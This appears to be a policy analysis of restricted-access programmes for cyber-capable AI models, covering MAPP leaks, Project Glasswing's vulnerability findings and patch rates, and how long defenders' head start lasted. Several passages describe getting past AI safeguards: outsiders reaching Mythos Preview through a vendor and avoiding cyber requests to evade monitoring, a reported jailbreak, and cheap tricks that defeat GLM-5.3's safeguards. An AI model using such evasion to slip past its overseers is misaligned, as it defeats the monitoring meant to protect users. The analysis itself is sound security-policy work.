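A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. But Anthropic's help page on the programme includes no appeal procedure and doesn't mention whether an expelled member may reapply. OpenAI's August announcement describes monitoring and approved uses but doesn't explain how a member might challenge a suspension.

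Mistakes are likely because authorised penetration testing looks so much like an attack. Suppose a tester tries to break into a bank's systems at the bank's request, and the developer closes her account. Even if she has a signed contract showing that the bank authorised the test, without an appeals process she can only email the developer and hope someone reads it before the job is due.

Developers have a reason not to explain their decisions in detail, since doing so would teach an impostor how to avoid detection. But they could hear an appeal without giving a detailed explanation. An employee who had no part in the original decision could look at the contract, phone the bank and restore the account if the user's story is true.

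## How have early warnings and restricted models leaked?

Vetting, confidentiality agreements and the risk of losing access give members reason to be careful. Microsoft has relied on all three since 2008 in its Active Protections Program (MAPP), through which it tells security firms about flaws shortly before releasing the fixes. Microsoft has publicly expelled one member for leaking and has suspected others of it. Anthropic also vetted Glasswing's members, but outsiders reportedly began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

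### What Microsoft tells its partners

Microsoft publishes most of its security fixes on one Tuesday a month. When Microsoft (2008) announced MAPP, it said that exploits for the newly fixed flaws sometimes appeared within hours. An antivirus company that first learned of a flaw that Tuesday had to study it at the same time as the attackers.

Advance notice lets a MAPP member prepare a defence. If a flaw lets someone take over a server by sending it a malformed request, for instance, the member can write a rule that blocks such requests from Tuesday onwards.

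Under Microsoft's current rules, the lowest tier gets six hours' notice. Members with a good record can get 24 hours, and experienced members that share their own threat data can get five days. A few invited firms also help test the guidance. Some members used to get more notice. The Wire China reported in 2025 that most got 24 hours but a small group got up to two weeks.

MAPP members sign a non-disclosure agreement. They must write their own protections and tell Microsoft if they have a duty to report vulnerabilities to anyone else. They may not sell attack tools, even for penetration testing, so some firms that qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access could not join. Thirty days after each release, members report which flaws they have built protections against. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that do too little.

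### A confirmed leak in 2012

In March 2012, someone leaked a proof-of-concept exploit for a serious flaw in Windows. The researcher who found the flaw had reported it to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which passes researchers' findings on to software makers. ZDI quickly denied leaking the code. SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security response centre, which suggested that it came from Microsoft or someone Microsoft had trusted with it. Microsoft director Yunsun Wee confirmed that members of the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) had received details of the flaw before the patch came out (Wee 2012).

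*MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced in May that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese member, had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft expelled the firm and tightened its controls. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reports that Microsoft would not explain how it had identified DPTech or what the firm had done. DPTech may have leaked the exploit code deliberately or through carelessness.

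Microsoft had already released the patch when it acknowledged the leak, so customers who had installed the patch were safe. The leak mainly saved attackers the work of studying the patch and writing their own exploit.

### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

Later suspicions of leaks were harder to settle. In 2021, hackers linked to China broke into tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Microsoft reportedly investigated two Chinese MAPP members, whose names are not public.

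Four years later, attackers broke into SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. The warning dates in this table come from Dustin Childs of ZDI, cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates the flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin |
| 24 June | Microsoft warns MAPP members, 14 days before the patch |
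| 3 July | It sends another warning, five days before the patch |
| 7 July | It sends a third warning, and the first known attacks begin |
| 8 July | It releases a patch, which turns out to be incomplete |
| 21 July | It completes the repairs |

Microsoft attributed the SharePoint attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, reported that attackers took over more than 400 servers. The victims included the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons.

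Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the warnings to write the exploits. The timing supports this, because several groups began using a secret flaw at about the same time, one day before the patch. The exploit also got around that patch. The attackers may have known what the patch would contain, or Microsoft may have made it too narrow.

The three warnings came 14 days, five days and one day before the patch, roughly the notice that different tiers of members received. Most members may therefore not have heard until 7 July, the day the attacks began. If the leak came from MAPP, the most likely source is therefore one of the few members with earlier notice, although a firm that received a working exploit on 7 July could have passed it on within minutes.

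But other people also knew about the flaw. Childs' own organisation, ZDI, is part of Trend Micro, which ran the Berlin contest, so people there had known about it since May. ProPublica found that engineers in China maintained the version of SharePoint that the attackers exploited, though it is unclear whether they were involved in the attacks. The attackers could also have found the flaw themselves.

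Microsoft investigated a possible MAPP leak but declined to name a suspect. A leak is likely but not established, and it would not explain all of the damage, because attackers probably compromised many of the 400 servers after 8 July, when anyone could study the incomplete patch.

### A contract against a reporting law

At least 19 of MAPP's roughly 100 members were Chinese in 2025, according to a count by The Wire China. In 2021 China began requiring companies to report software flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Dakota Cary, a consultant on Chinese hacking, found that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, can see these reports. Twelve of the 19 firms had also agreed to supply vulnerabilities to a database that the security ministry runs.

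It is debatable whether a firm "discovers" a flaw that Microsoft tells it about. But the Chinese government could still demand that a Chinese firm with two weeks' notice hand over what it had promised Microsoft to keep secret, and the firm would find it difficult to refuse. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese hackers' use of zero-days had increased after the rule took effect. The increase fits the theory that the reports reach hackers, but it could have other causes.

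In August 2025 Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to firms in countries where the law requires them to report vulnerabilities to the government. These firms now get a general written description six hours before the patch. This largely removes the conflict, since they can wait until the flaw is public and still report it within 48 hours.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thought the decision appeared to confirm that MAPP information was reaching Chinese government hackers. In *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), it urges other American companies to exclude Chinese firms from similar groups. But Microsoft had good reason to restrict access even if it never found a leaker, because the reporting law created an obvious risk. Microsoft also only reduced Chinese firms' access, and in June 2026 its list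 of partners still included Alibaba, Baidu and several other Chinese companies.

### Outsiders use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. The report relied on an unnamed source and documents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration.

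One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined this person's access with information from a data breach at another company, which helped them find the model. They didn't need to break into a Glasswing member or defeat the model's safeguards.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The group therefore seems to have gained access to the model, as if with a stolen login, rather than a copy of its weights, and Anthropic could end that access.

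The users reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks to escape notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, likewise found no report of attacks. That was lucky, since people with worse intentions could have spent the two weeks collecting zero-day vulnerabilities. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Punto Informatico's *Anche la Cina ha avuto accesso a Mythos di Anthropic?* reported in June that the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic found out and cut it off. Bloomberg published its report exactly two weeks after the launch, so Anthropic may well have learned of the problem from journalists.

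Rumours of a more serious leak followed. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said the government suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it got access or how the White House found out. Fortune (2026) described a later version of the story, in which the group used a jailbreak discovered by Amazon. That would be a failure of safeguards, but not necessarily of vetting. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos in their discussions of the jailbreak and the export limits. The suspicion shouldn't be counted as a second leak on this evidence.

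### How the risk grows with the group

As with embargoes, a leak becomes more likely as the group grows. If each of n members has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, the same formula as for embargoes. That is about 39% for 50 members, roughly Glasswing's size in April, and 87% for 200, its size after the June expansion.

MAPP's record suggests that a yearly leak risk of 1% per member may be too high. If MAPP had about 100 members throughout its first 17 years, that risk would have produced about 17 leaks, but there was one confirmed leak and at least two suspected ones. One leak in 1,700 member-years is a yearly risk of about 0.06% per member, and three leaks would make it about 0.18%.

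| Yearly risk per member | Chance of a leak with 50 members | With 200 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 3% | 11% |
| 0.18% | 9% | 30% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% |

These estimates are rough because MAPP's membership changed over time and the public record is bound to miss some leaks. A spy who uses a warning quietly may never be caught. Access to a model like Mythos is also more valuable to a thief than a month's warnings about Microsoft products, so AI programmes could easily do worse than MAPP.

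Counting only members understates the risk of a leak. Unauthorized access to Mythos came through a contractor that tested models. David Lindner, a security chief interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, estimated that thousands of people probably had access through the companies in Glasswing. If 5,000 people each have a one in 10,000 chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one does is 39%.

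Some members are much riskier than others. Suppose 199 members each have a 0.1% risk of leaking and one careless member has a 20% risk. The group's chance of a leak is 34%. Removing the careless member reduces it to 18%, while removing 100 of the careful ones only reduces it to 28%. A developer that can identify its riskiest members therefore gains more from excluding them than from keeping the whole group small, but it may not know which they are until something goes wrong.

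Members' risks are also connected. Suppose 50 members rely on the same contractor, and the only danger is a 1% chance that someone breaks into it. Each member still has a 1% risk, but the chance of any leak is 1%, instead of the 39% it would be if the risks were independent. A break-in would, however, expose all 50 members at once. A shared law connects risks in a similar way. If the Chinese government can demand warnings from any of 19 firms, expelling one of them does little to stop the government from getting the warnings.

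### What the remedies cost defenders

Microsoft's written descriptions reveal less to a leaker, but they also make it harder for honest firms to build protections. Without an exploit to test against, a firm may ship a rule that misses real attacks or blocks harmless traffic. The people who then get weaker protection include Microsoft's own customers in China. Withholding detail is also less effective than it used to be. Chainguard found the PHP flaws in one night with only a hint and an AI model, so a hostile government could probably learn a lot from a general description.

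Shorter notice is safer, because a warning that leaks six hours before the patch gives attackers a zero-day for only six hours. But it also gives members just six hours to write, test and distribute a protection. Giving trusted firms more time preserves most of the benefit, provided that Microsoft chooses those firms well. It chose at least one badly if the SharePoint leak came from a member with two weeks' notice.

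AI developers can also stagger access by starting with a few members and adding more once the controls have proved effective. That might limit later leaks, but it wouldn't have stopped the April leak, which began on the first day and didn't involve a Glasswing member.

The markers in the 2012 exploit linked it to Microsoft's material, but identifying the leaker from the code alone would take a different mark for each member. Such marks would place almost no burden on defenders. If a file has seven places where Microsoft can choose between two harmless variants, it can make 128 distinguishable copies, enough for every MAPP member. A leaker can defeat this by rewriting the code, or two members can compare their copies and remove the differences. Microsoft also can't read the mark unless it obtains the leaked file, so the method works better against careless firms than against spies.

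AI developers have an advantage over Microsoft here because they can monitor how members use a model. But monitoring for dangerous requests would have achieved little in April, since the outsiders reportedly avoided making any. Anthropic would have done better to check whether each person using the contractor's access was entitled to it. The strict login and device rules in its upper tiers may help, but only if contractors have to follow them too.

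Monitoring also reduces members' privacy. A bank that scans its own software with Mythos shows Anthropic both the code and its flaws. Anthropic usually keeps this data for 30 days, which gives thieves another place to look for it. In September Anthropic introduced a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with "zero data retention", according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). This is better for privacy, but if a thief gets past the automated checks, Anthropic may have no record of which flaws the thief found and so be unable to warn the maintainers.

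Expulsion punishes a leaker and may deter others, but it comes after the damage. Microsoft took about two months to announce DPTech's removal. Expulsion also requires evidence, which Microsoft may not have had in 2021 or 2025, and the expelled firm's customers lose early protection although they did nothing wrong. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that keeping Chinese firms in MAPP is still worthwhile because it helps the United States see what China can do. He wants consequences for leaks but admits that it is hard to decide what they should be.

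Cutting off whole categories of users avoids the need to identify a culprit, but more defenders lose access. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, although the reported suspicion was about a group linked to China. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

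Restricting access to a short list has a similar drawback. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that in April, members of an online forum had access to Mythos while CISA, the agency responsible for protecting America's critical infrastructure, did not.

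## What has Project Glasswing found and fixed?

Glasswing is only worth the risk of leaks if it gets a lot of software fixed. Its members search mostly their own code and publish little about the results. Separately, Anthropic scans open-source software, reports what it finds to the maintainers and publishes enough for outsiders to check some of its figures. These open-source figures are better evidence than the members' figures, though far smaller.

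### What the members report

In May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic wrote that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, though it may also have searched harder the second time. Mozilla's result is more useful than Cloudflare's because it includes repairs and Firefox's code is public.

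In October Anthropic announced that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. The 129,000 isn't comparable with the 10,000 from May, which included only the most serious flaws.

The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some of the partners. Fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The survey therefore gives no total for repairs, which matter most.

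The Hacker News reported that Anthropic called the figure an undercount and expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher". That is possible, but companies with impressive results may have been more willing to answer. If 40 of 200 members replied, for example, multiplying their total by five would assume that the other 160 found just as many flaws on average. If those 160 found half as many on average, the right multiplier would be three. The total may also count some flaws more than once, because several members may have scanned the same open-source library.

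Outsiders can't check any of this, since the members presumably verified their own findings, mostly in private code. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, and it has promised more information once users have installed the patches. But publishing the number of patches each member has released wouldn't help an attacker.

Patch counts offer some evidence that companies are fixing more vulnerabilities. Anthropic noted in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its monthly number of patches to keep growing. Other tools and researchers may have contributed to both increases.

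### Anthropic's open-source scans

By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities. The table shows what happened to the ones the model rated high or critical.

| Stage | Flaws | What the ratio means |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% of all suspected flaws |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
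| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those reviewed |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers (estimate) | 530 | Includes some that nobody had reviewed |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

Six outside security firms did most of the reviews, and Anthropic did a few itself. Reviewers tried to reproduce each reported flaw and rated its severity again. The model seldom reported a flaw that didn't exist, but more than a third of the findings it rated high or critical were less serious or not real.

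Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be high or critical severity. This assumes that the unreviewed findings were as likely to hold up as the reviewed ones. If reviewers started with the most convincing findings and only 40% of the rest hold up, there would still be about 2,900 serious flaws in widely used software.

One vulnerability that Project Glasswing found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites, so a fake bank site would look genuine. The maintainers have since patched the vulnerability.

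The 530 reported flaws include 175 that the model had rated high or critical but no person had checked, so they aren't a subset of the 1,094. These 175 were among 1,129 unchecked reports that Anthropic had sent to maintainers who had asked to receive findings immediately. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

Only 75 of the 530 flaws had a patch. Anthropic offered three explanations: most of the 90-day disclosure periods had barely begun, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Its two-week average for patching a serious flaw almost certainly excludes flaws that were still unpatched, so it probably understates how long patching takes.

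The security expert Bruce Schneier found it weird that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). In May it was too early to blame the programme for the low number of patches, but by November the 90 days had run out for all the reports from the spring.

### VulnCheck's count

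VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the best-known critique of the results. Patrick Garrity based it on the public ledger where Anthropic records its open-source findings. On 2 November, Anthropic reported 37,966 findings. The ledger marked 217 of them as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Garrity also counted 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published this year, and reported that attackers had exploited two of the 442.

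The individual numbers are right, but dividing 217 by 37,966 is misleading. Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability as a finding before anyone has checked it, and most of these findings had never reached the maintainers who would have to fix them.

The ledger's "fixed" label also misses many patches. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared Garrity's figures with Anthropic's dashboard, a separate summary of the same work. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and maintainers had since patched 629 of these findings (12%), compared with Garrity's 0.6% of all findings. The dashboard had shown 421 patches at the time of his September review, so maintainers had added 208 since then, not 15.

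The 12% patch rate is low even allowing for how recent many of the reports were. In early September the ledger listed only about 2,300 reports as sent, and even if all 629 patches were for those older reports, about 27% of them would have been patched. Companies that scan their own code do much better. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. These companies have paid staff and don't need to coordinate with an outside finder.

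Garrity also misread the roughly 1,650 findings that the ledger marked as duplicates. He took them as confirmation of his warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic withheld them, but Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. Anthropic wasted effort on the duplicates, but they don't show that anyone else found the flaws first.

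Garrity's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), provides better evidence for his warning. It identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

He is also right to be wary of Anthropic's "true positive rate", which had risen to 94.2%. It covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, or 17% of the total, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix. The high rate therefore shows that the reviewed findings are mostly real, but not that they are useful.

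Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Of the findings both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Overloaded maintainers rely on these ratings to decide what to fix first, so exaggerated ratings do some harm even when the flaw is real.

Garrity found 442 CVEs, more than the 217 published results in Anthropic's ledger, but his count still covers only part of Glasswing. As Cornelißen points out, the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Even if a partner gives such a flaw a CVE number, it may not mention Anthropic.

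### Does low exploitation mean low value?

Two of the 442 flaws were exploited, one in Ghost, a publishing system, and one in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a file-sharing program. Garrity considers this low number a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

The exploitation rate is low, but not strikingly so. VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026 found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI, or 1.3%, which is roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities. At that rate, about six of Anthropic's 442 flaws would have been exploited. The lower number could be due to chance, and attackers have had less time to exploit the newest flaws.

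Of the first 300 flaws Garrity counted, 180 had a high or critical rating. But attackers don't choose flaws by rating alone. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, told Todd that they consider whether they can reach a vulnerable system and whether an attack would be worth the cost.

Exploitation would also be low if Glasswing worked and maintainers patched the flaws before attackers knew about them. But the result would look the same if attackers would never have tried to exploit those flaws. It would help to compare Anthropic's findings with flaws of similar severity, in similar software, that other people found and maintainers patched equally fast.

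The count of exploited CVEs also leaves out flaws without a CVE. Anthropic has thousands of findings it hasn't yet reported. If someone is already exploiting one of those, Garrity's total won't include it.

VulnCheck has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities matter and benefits if most new findings don't. That may explain its harsh tone, but anyone can check most of its numbers. Cornelißen has an interest too, because he runs a small AI scanning project. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes that fix rate to checking every finding before reporting it, which Anthropic has found difficult to do for tens of thousands of findings.

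### What it is like to receive the reports

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet. It has an estimated 30 billion installations, in everything from phones to cars. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has published unusually detailed verdicts on Anthropic's findings.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first report, which covered 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg didn't have access to Mythos, so someone else ran the scan for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek, three were issues that curl's documentation already described, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity.

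In late October, curl signed up for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts. The model had rated one of them medium and the rest low. The curl team reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
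| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. (VulnCheck cites an earlier tally, made when the team had assessed only some of the reports.)

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. This difference may explain why Anthropic's accuracy figures sound so much better than some maintainers' experience. Curl had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a vulnerability, which may have lowered the second figure.

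curl is also harder to find flaws in than most software, because so many people have already searched it. But there was still plenty to find. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the security company Aisle with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year. Aisle used AI tools too, but its engineers worked closely with the project and wrote dozens of changes to the code themselves. Stenberg has nothing but praise for them, so he clearly doesn't object to AI as such.

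Stenberg does object to the volume of reports. He writes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that invented flaws have almost disappeared from them since the spring of 2026, which has made his job harder because he can't ignore reports that are mostly accurate. They are also far too long. Some of the 45 came with an almost correct patch, but more often someone had to read the whole report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting nearly two weeks later.

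Because of the flood of vulnerability reports, curl has asked people since 26 October to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that all the key maintainers feel overloaded and that more people can help if the work is public. Stenberg accepts that attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix is available, because the flaws are minor, and keeps the serious ones private. Over 90% of the reports in recent years have been below the severity that now requires secrecy.

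Anthropic is only partly responsible for the large number of bug reports maintainers receive. curl asked for the 45 reports, and Stenberg thinks other people with AI tools would probably have found and reported the same problems separately. Restricting Mythos therefore doesn't protect maintainers from this volume of reports, since many weaker models can also find bugs.

### Money, reviewers and an opt-in scanner

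After its donations in April, Anthropic partnered with one of the recipients, Alpha-Omega, which helps maintainers sort and process bug reports. The $35 million from August comes as credits, which volunteers can use to help draft patches, but the credits don't pay them for the time they spend checking those patches.

Outside reviewers do more to reduce the burden on maintainers. They discard false alarms, check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report before a maintainer hears anything. But they can't keep up with the number of suspected flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put that number at over 29,000 in early October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By early November, the number of suspected flaws had grown by almost 9,000 and the number reviewed by only a few hundred.

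OSS Scanner avoids this by skipping human review and sending the model's reports straight to the maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *OSS Scanner* that this solves Anthropic's problem, but solves the maintainers' only if they have time to check the reports themselves.

Maintainers were already doing much of that work. By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that had asked for them (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Its November total, with duplicates removed, was 5,087 reports of all kinds. So humans had probably not reviewed most of the reports that maintainers received, and the 94.2% accuracy rate doesn't apply to those.

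Joining is at least voluntary. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* accepts established projects that many others depend on, and sensibly recommends the service to those that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The two volunteers who maintain the file-unpacking library would do better to wait for reviewed reports, though a flaw in their library might then spend months in Anthropic's queue.

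Curl is a well-organised project, but Stenberg says it may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial. Letting projects choose a minimum severity would help. If curl had asked only for findings rated high or critical, it would have received none of the 45 and missed five minor vulnerabilities, which its maintainers might have preferred.

### OpenAI's results

The PHP flaws were repaired after Calif's audit with restricted OpenAI models, a well-documented success for OpenAI's programme. The PHP Foundation didn't credit its earlier Mythos scan with showing the danger, but that doesn't prove OpenAI's model was better, because Calif's researchers are experts and may have searched differently.

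One success also can't show how often the programme leads to a repair. OpenAI's counts of approved organisations and scanned projects measure how many defenders it reaches, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's 629 patches. A comparison would need the number of flaws each company's users reported, the share that maintainers confirmed and the share they patched, preferably for the same kinds of software.

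## Does a head start for selected defenders make others safer?

Most people who run PHP websites have never dealt with Calif or OpenAI, but the repair that followed Calif's audit protects any of them who install it. Supporters of trusted access hope for the same effect on a much larger scale. Their argument has four steps:

1. Attackers will sooner or later get the same capability, whatever one developer does.
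2. Defenders who get it first can find flaws that attackers would otherwise have used.
3. Maintainers fix those flaws, and users install the fixes, before attackers catch up.
4. People outside the group use the same software, so the fixes protect them too.

Members have been finding flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs of 21 notable organisations and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Epoch AI cautions that higher spending may explain the increase. With the credits that Glasswing's members received, an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

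Outsiders benefit mainly from fixes to software that they use too, and even those fixes have to arrive in time.

### A timetable for one fix

Suppose attackers get the capability 180 days after the selected defenders. The table follows two flaws that defenders find on day 0. All the numbers are invented.

| | Prompt maintainer | Overloaded maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer starts work | Day 0 | Day 150 |
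| Patch comes out | Day 14 | Day 164 |
| Most users have installed it | Day 120 | Day 270 |
| Attackers get the capability | Day 180 | Day 180 |

The head start lasts 60 days longer than needed to protect users from the first flaw. In the second case, most users are still exposed when attackers catch up, and they stay exposed for up to 90 days.

The date of discovery matters too. Even with a prompt maintainer, a fix takes 120 days to reach most users, so the head start fully covers only flaws that defenders find in the first 60 days. A flaw found on day 100 reaches most users on day 220. (Users who install it sooner still benefit.)

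If most users installed a patch within 30 days instead of 106, defenders would have 136 useful days of searching instead of 60. Keeping the model away from attackers for another 76 days would have the same effect but is probably harder.

### How long the head start lasted

In early June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was much quicker. On the day Glasswing launched, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for its own restricted programme. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

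Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were less evenly matched than they first looked. Some comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and many of the tests were too easy to show a difference between the models. Epoch AI, which also used harder tests, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

Anthropic then shortened Glasswing members' exclusive period by releasing Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards, on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing's launch. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. Its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 might also block some legitimate security work. From then on, attackers could pay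 to use a Mythos-class model, and the defenders' head start depended on those safeguards.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a better measure of when the head start ended, because their developers can't monitor users or close accounts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent ones, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders, and warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump Mythos Preview made.

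In July it seemed they might not do so soon. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. (CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI.) Kimi K3 didn't produce a complete exploit for any of the flaws. It did finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, although that network had no active defenders.

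Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said full access would follow two weeks later, 143 days after Glasswing's launch. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Mythos Preview for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. They wrote that Glasswing had given defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, "but those models have now arrived."

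*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites tests in which GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known V8 flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second set of tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, and Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards costs about $1,200.

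Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making Z.ai's model look dangerous. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the security firm Irregular found it the strongest open model it had tested. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

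The head start over people who can download a model therefore lasted 143 days, a little under five months. Anthropic's forecast was about many companies and Z.ai is only one, but one downloadable model is enough for attackers. If a fix takes 120 days to reach most users, as in the invented timetable, the head start fully covers only the flaws that members found in the first 23 days. The 150 or so organisations that joined in June did so on day 56, after that period had ended.

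The defenders' head start over some others was even shorter. Members of the online forum had Mythos Preview on the first day. In June the Chinese security company 360 announced what it called "China's version of Mythos" (Fadilpašić, 2026). A state could also have a comparable model that it has never announced.

On the other hand, members have moved on to better models. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test that gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. So members still have a head start, but attackers are now fairly well equipped.

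### Patches as instructions for attackers

Every patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and models like Mythos make that information more useful. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write an exploit from the description of a known flaw, which is close to what an attacker does with a new patch.

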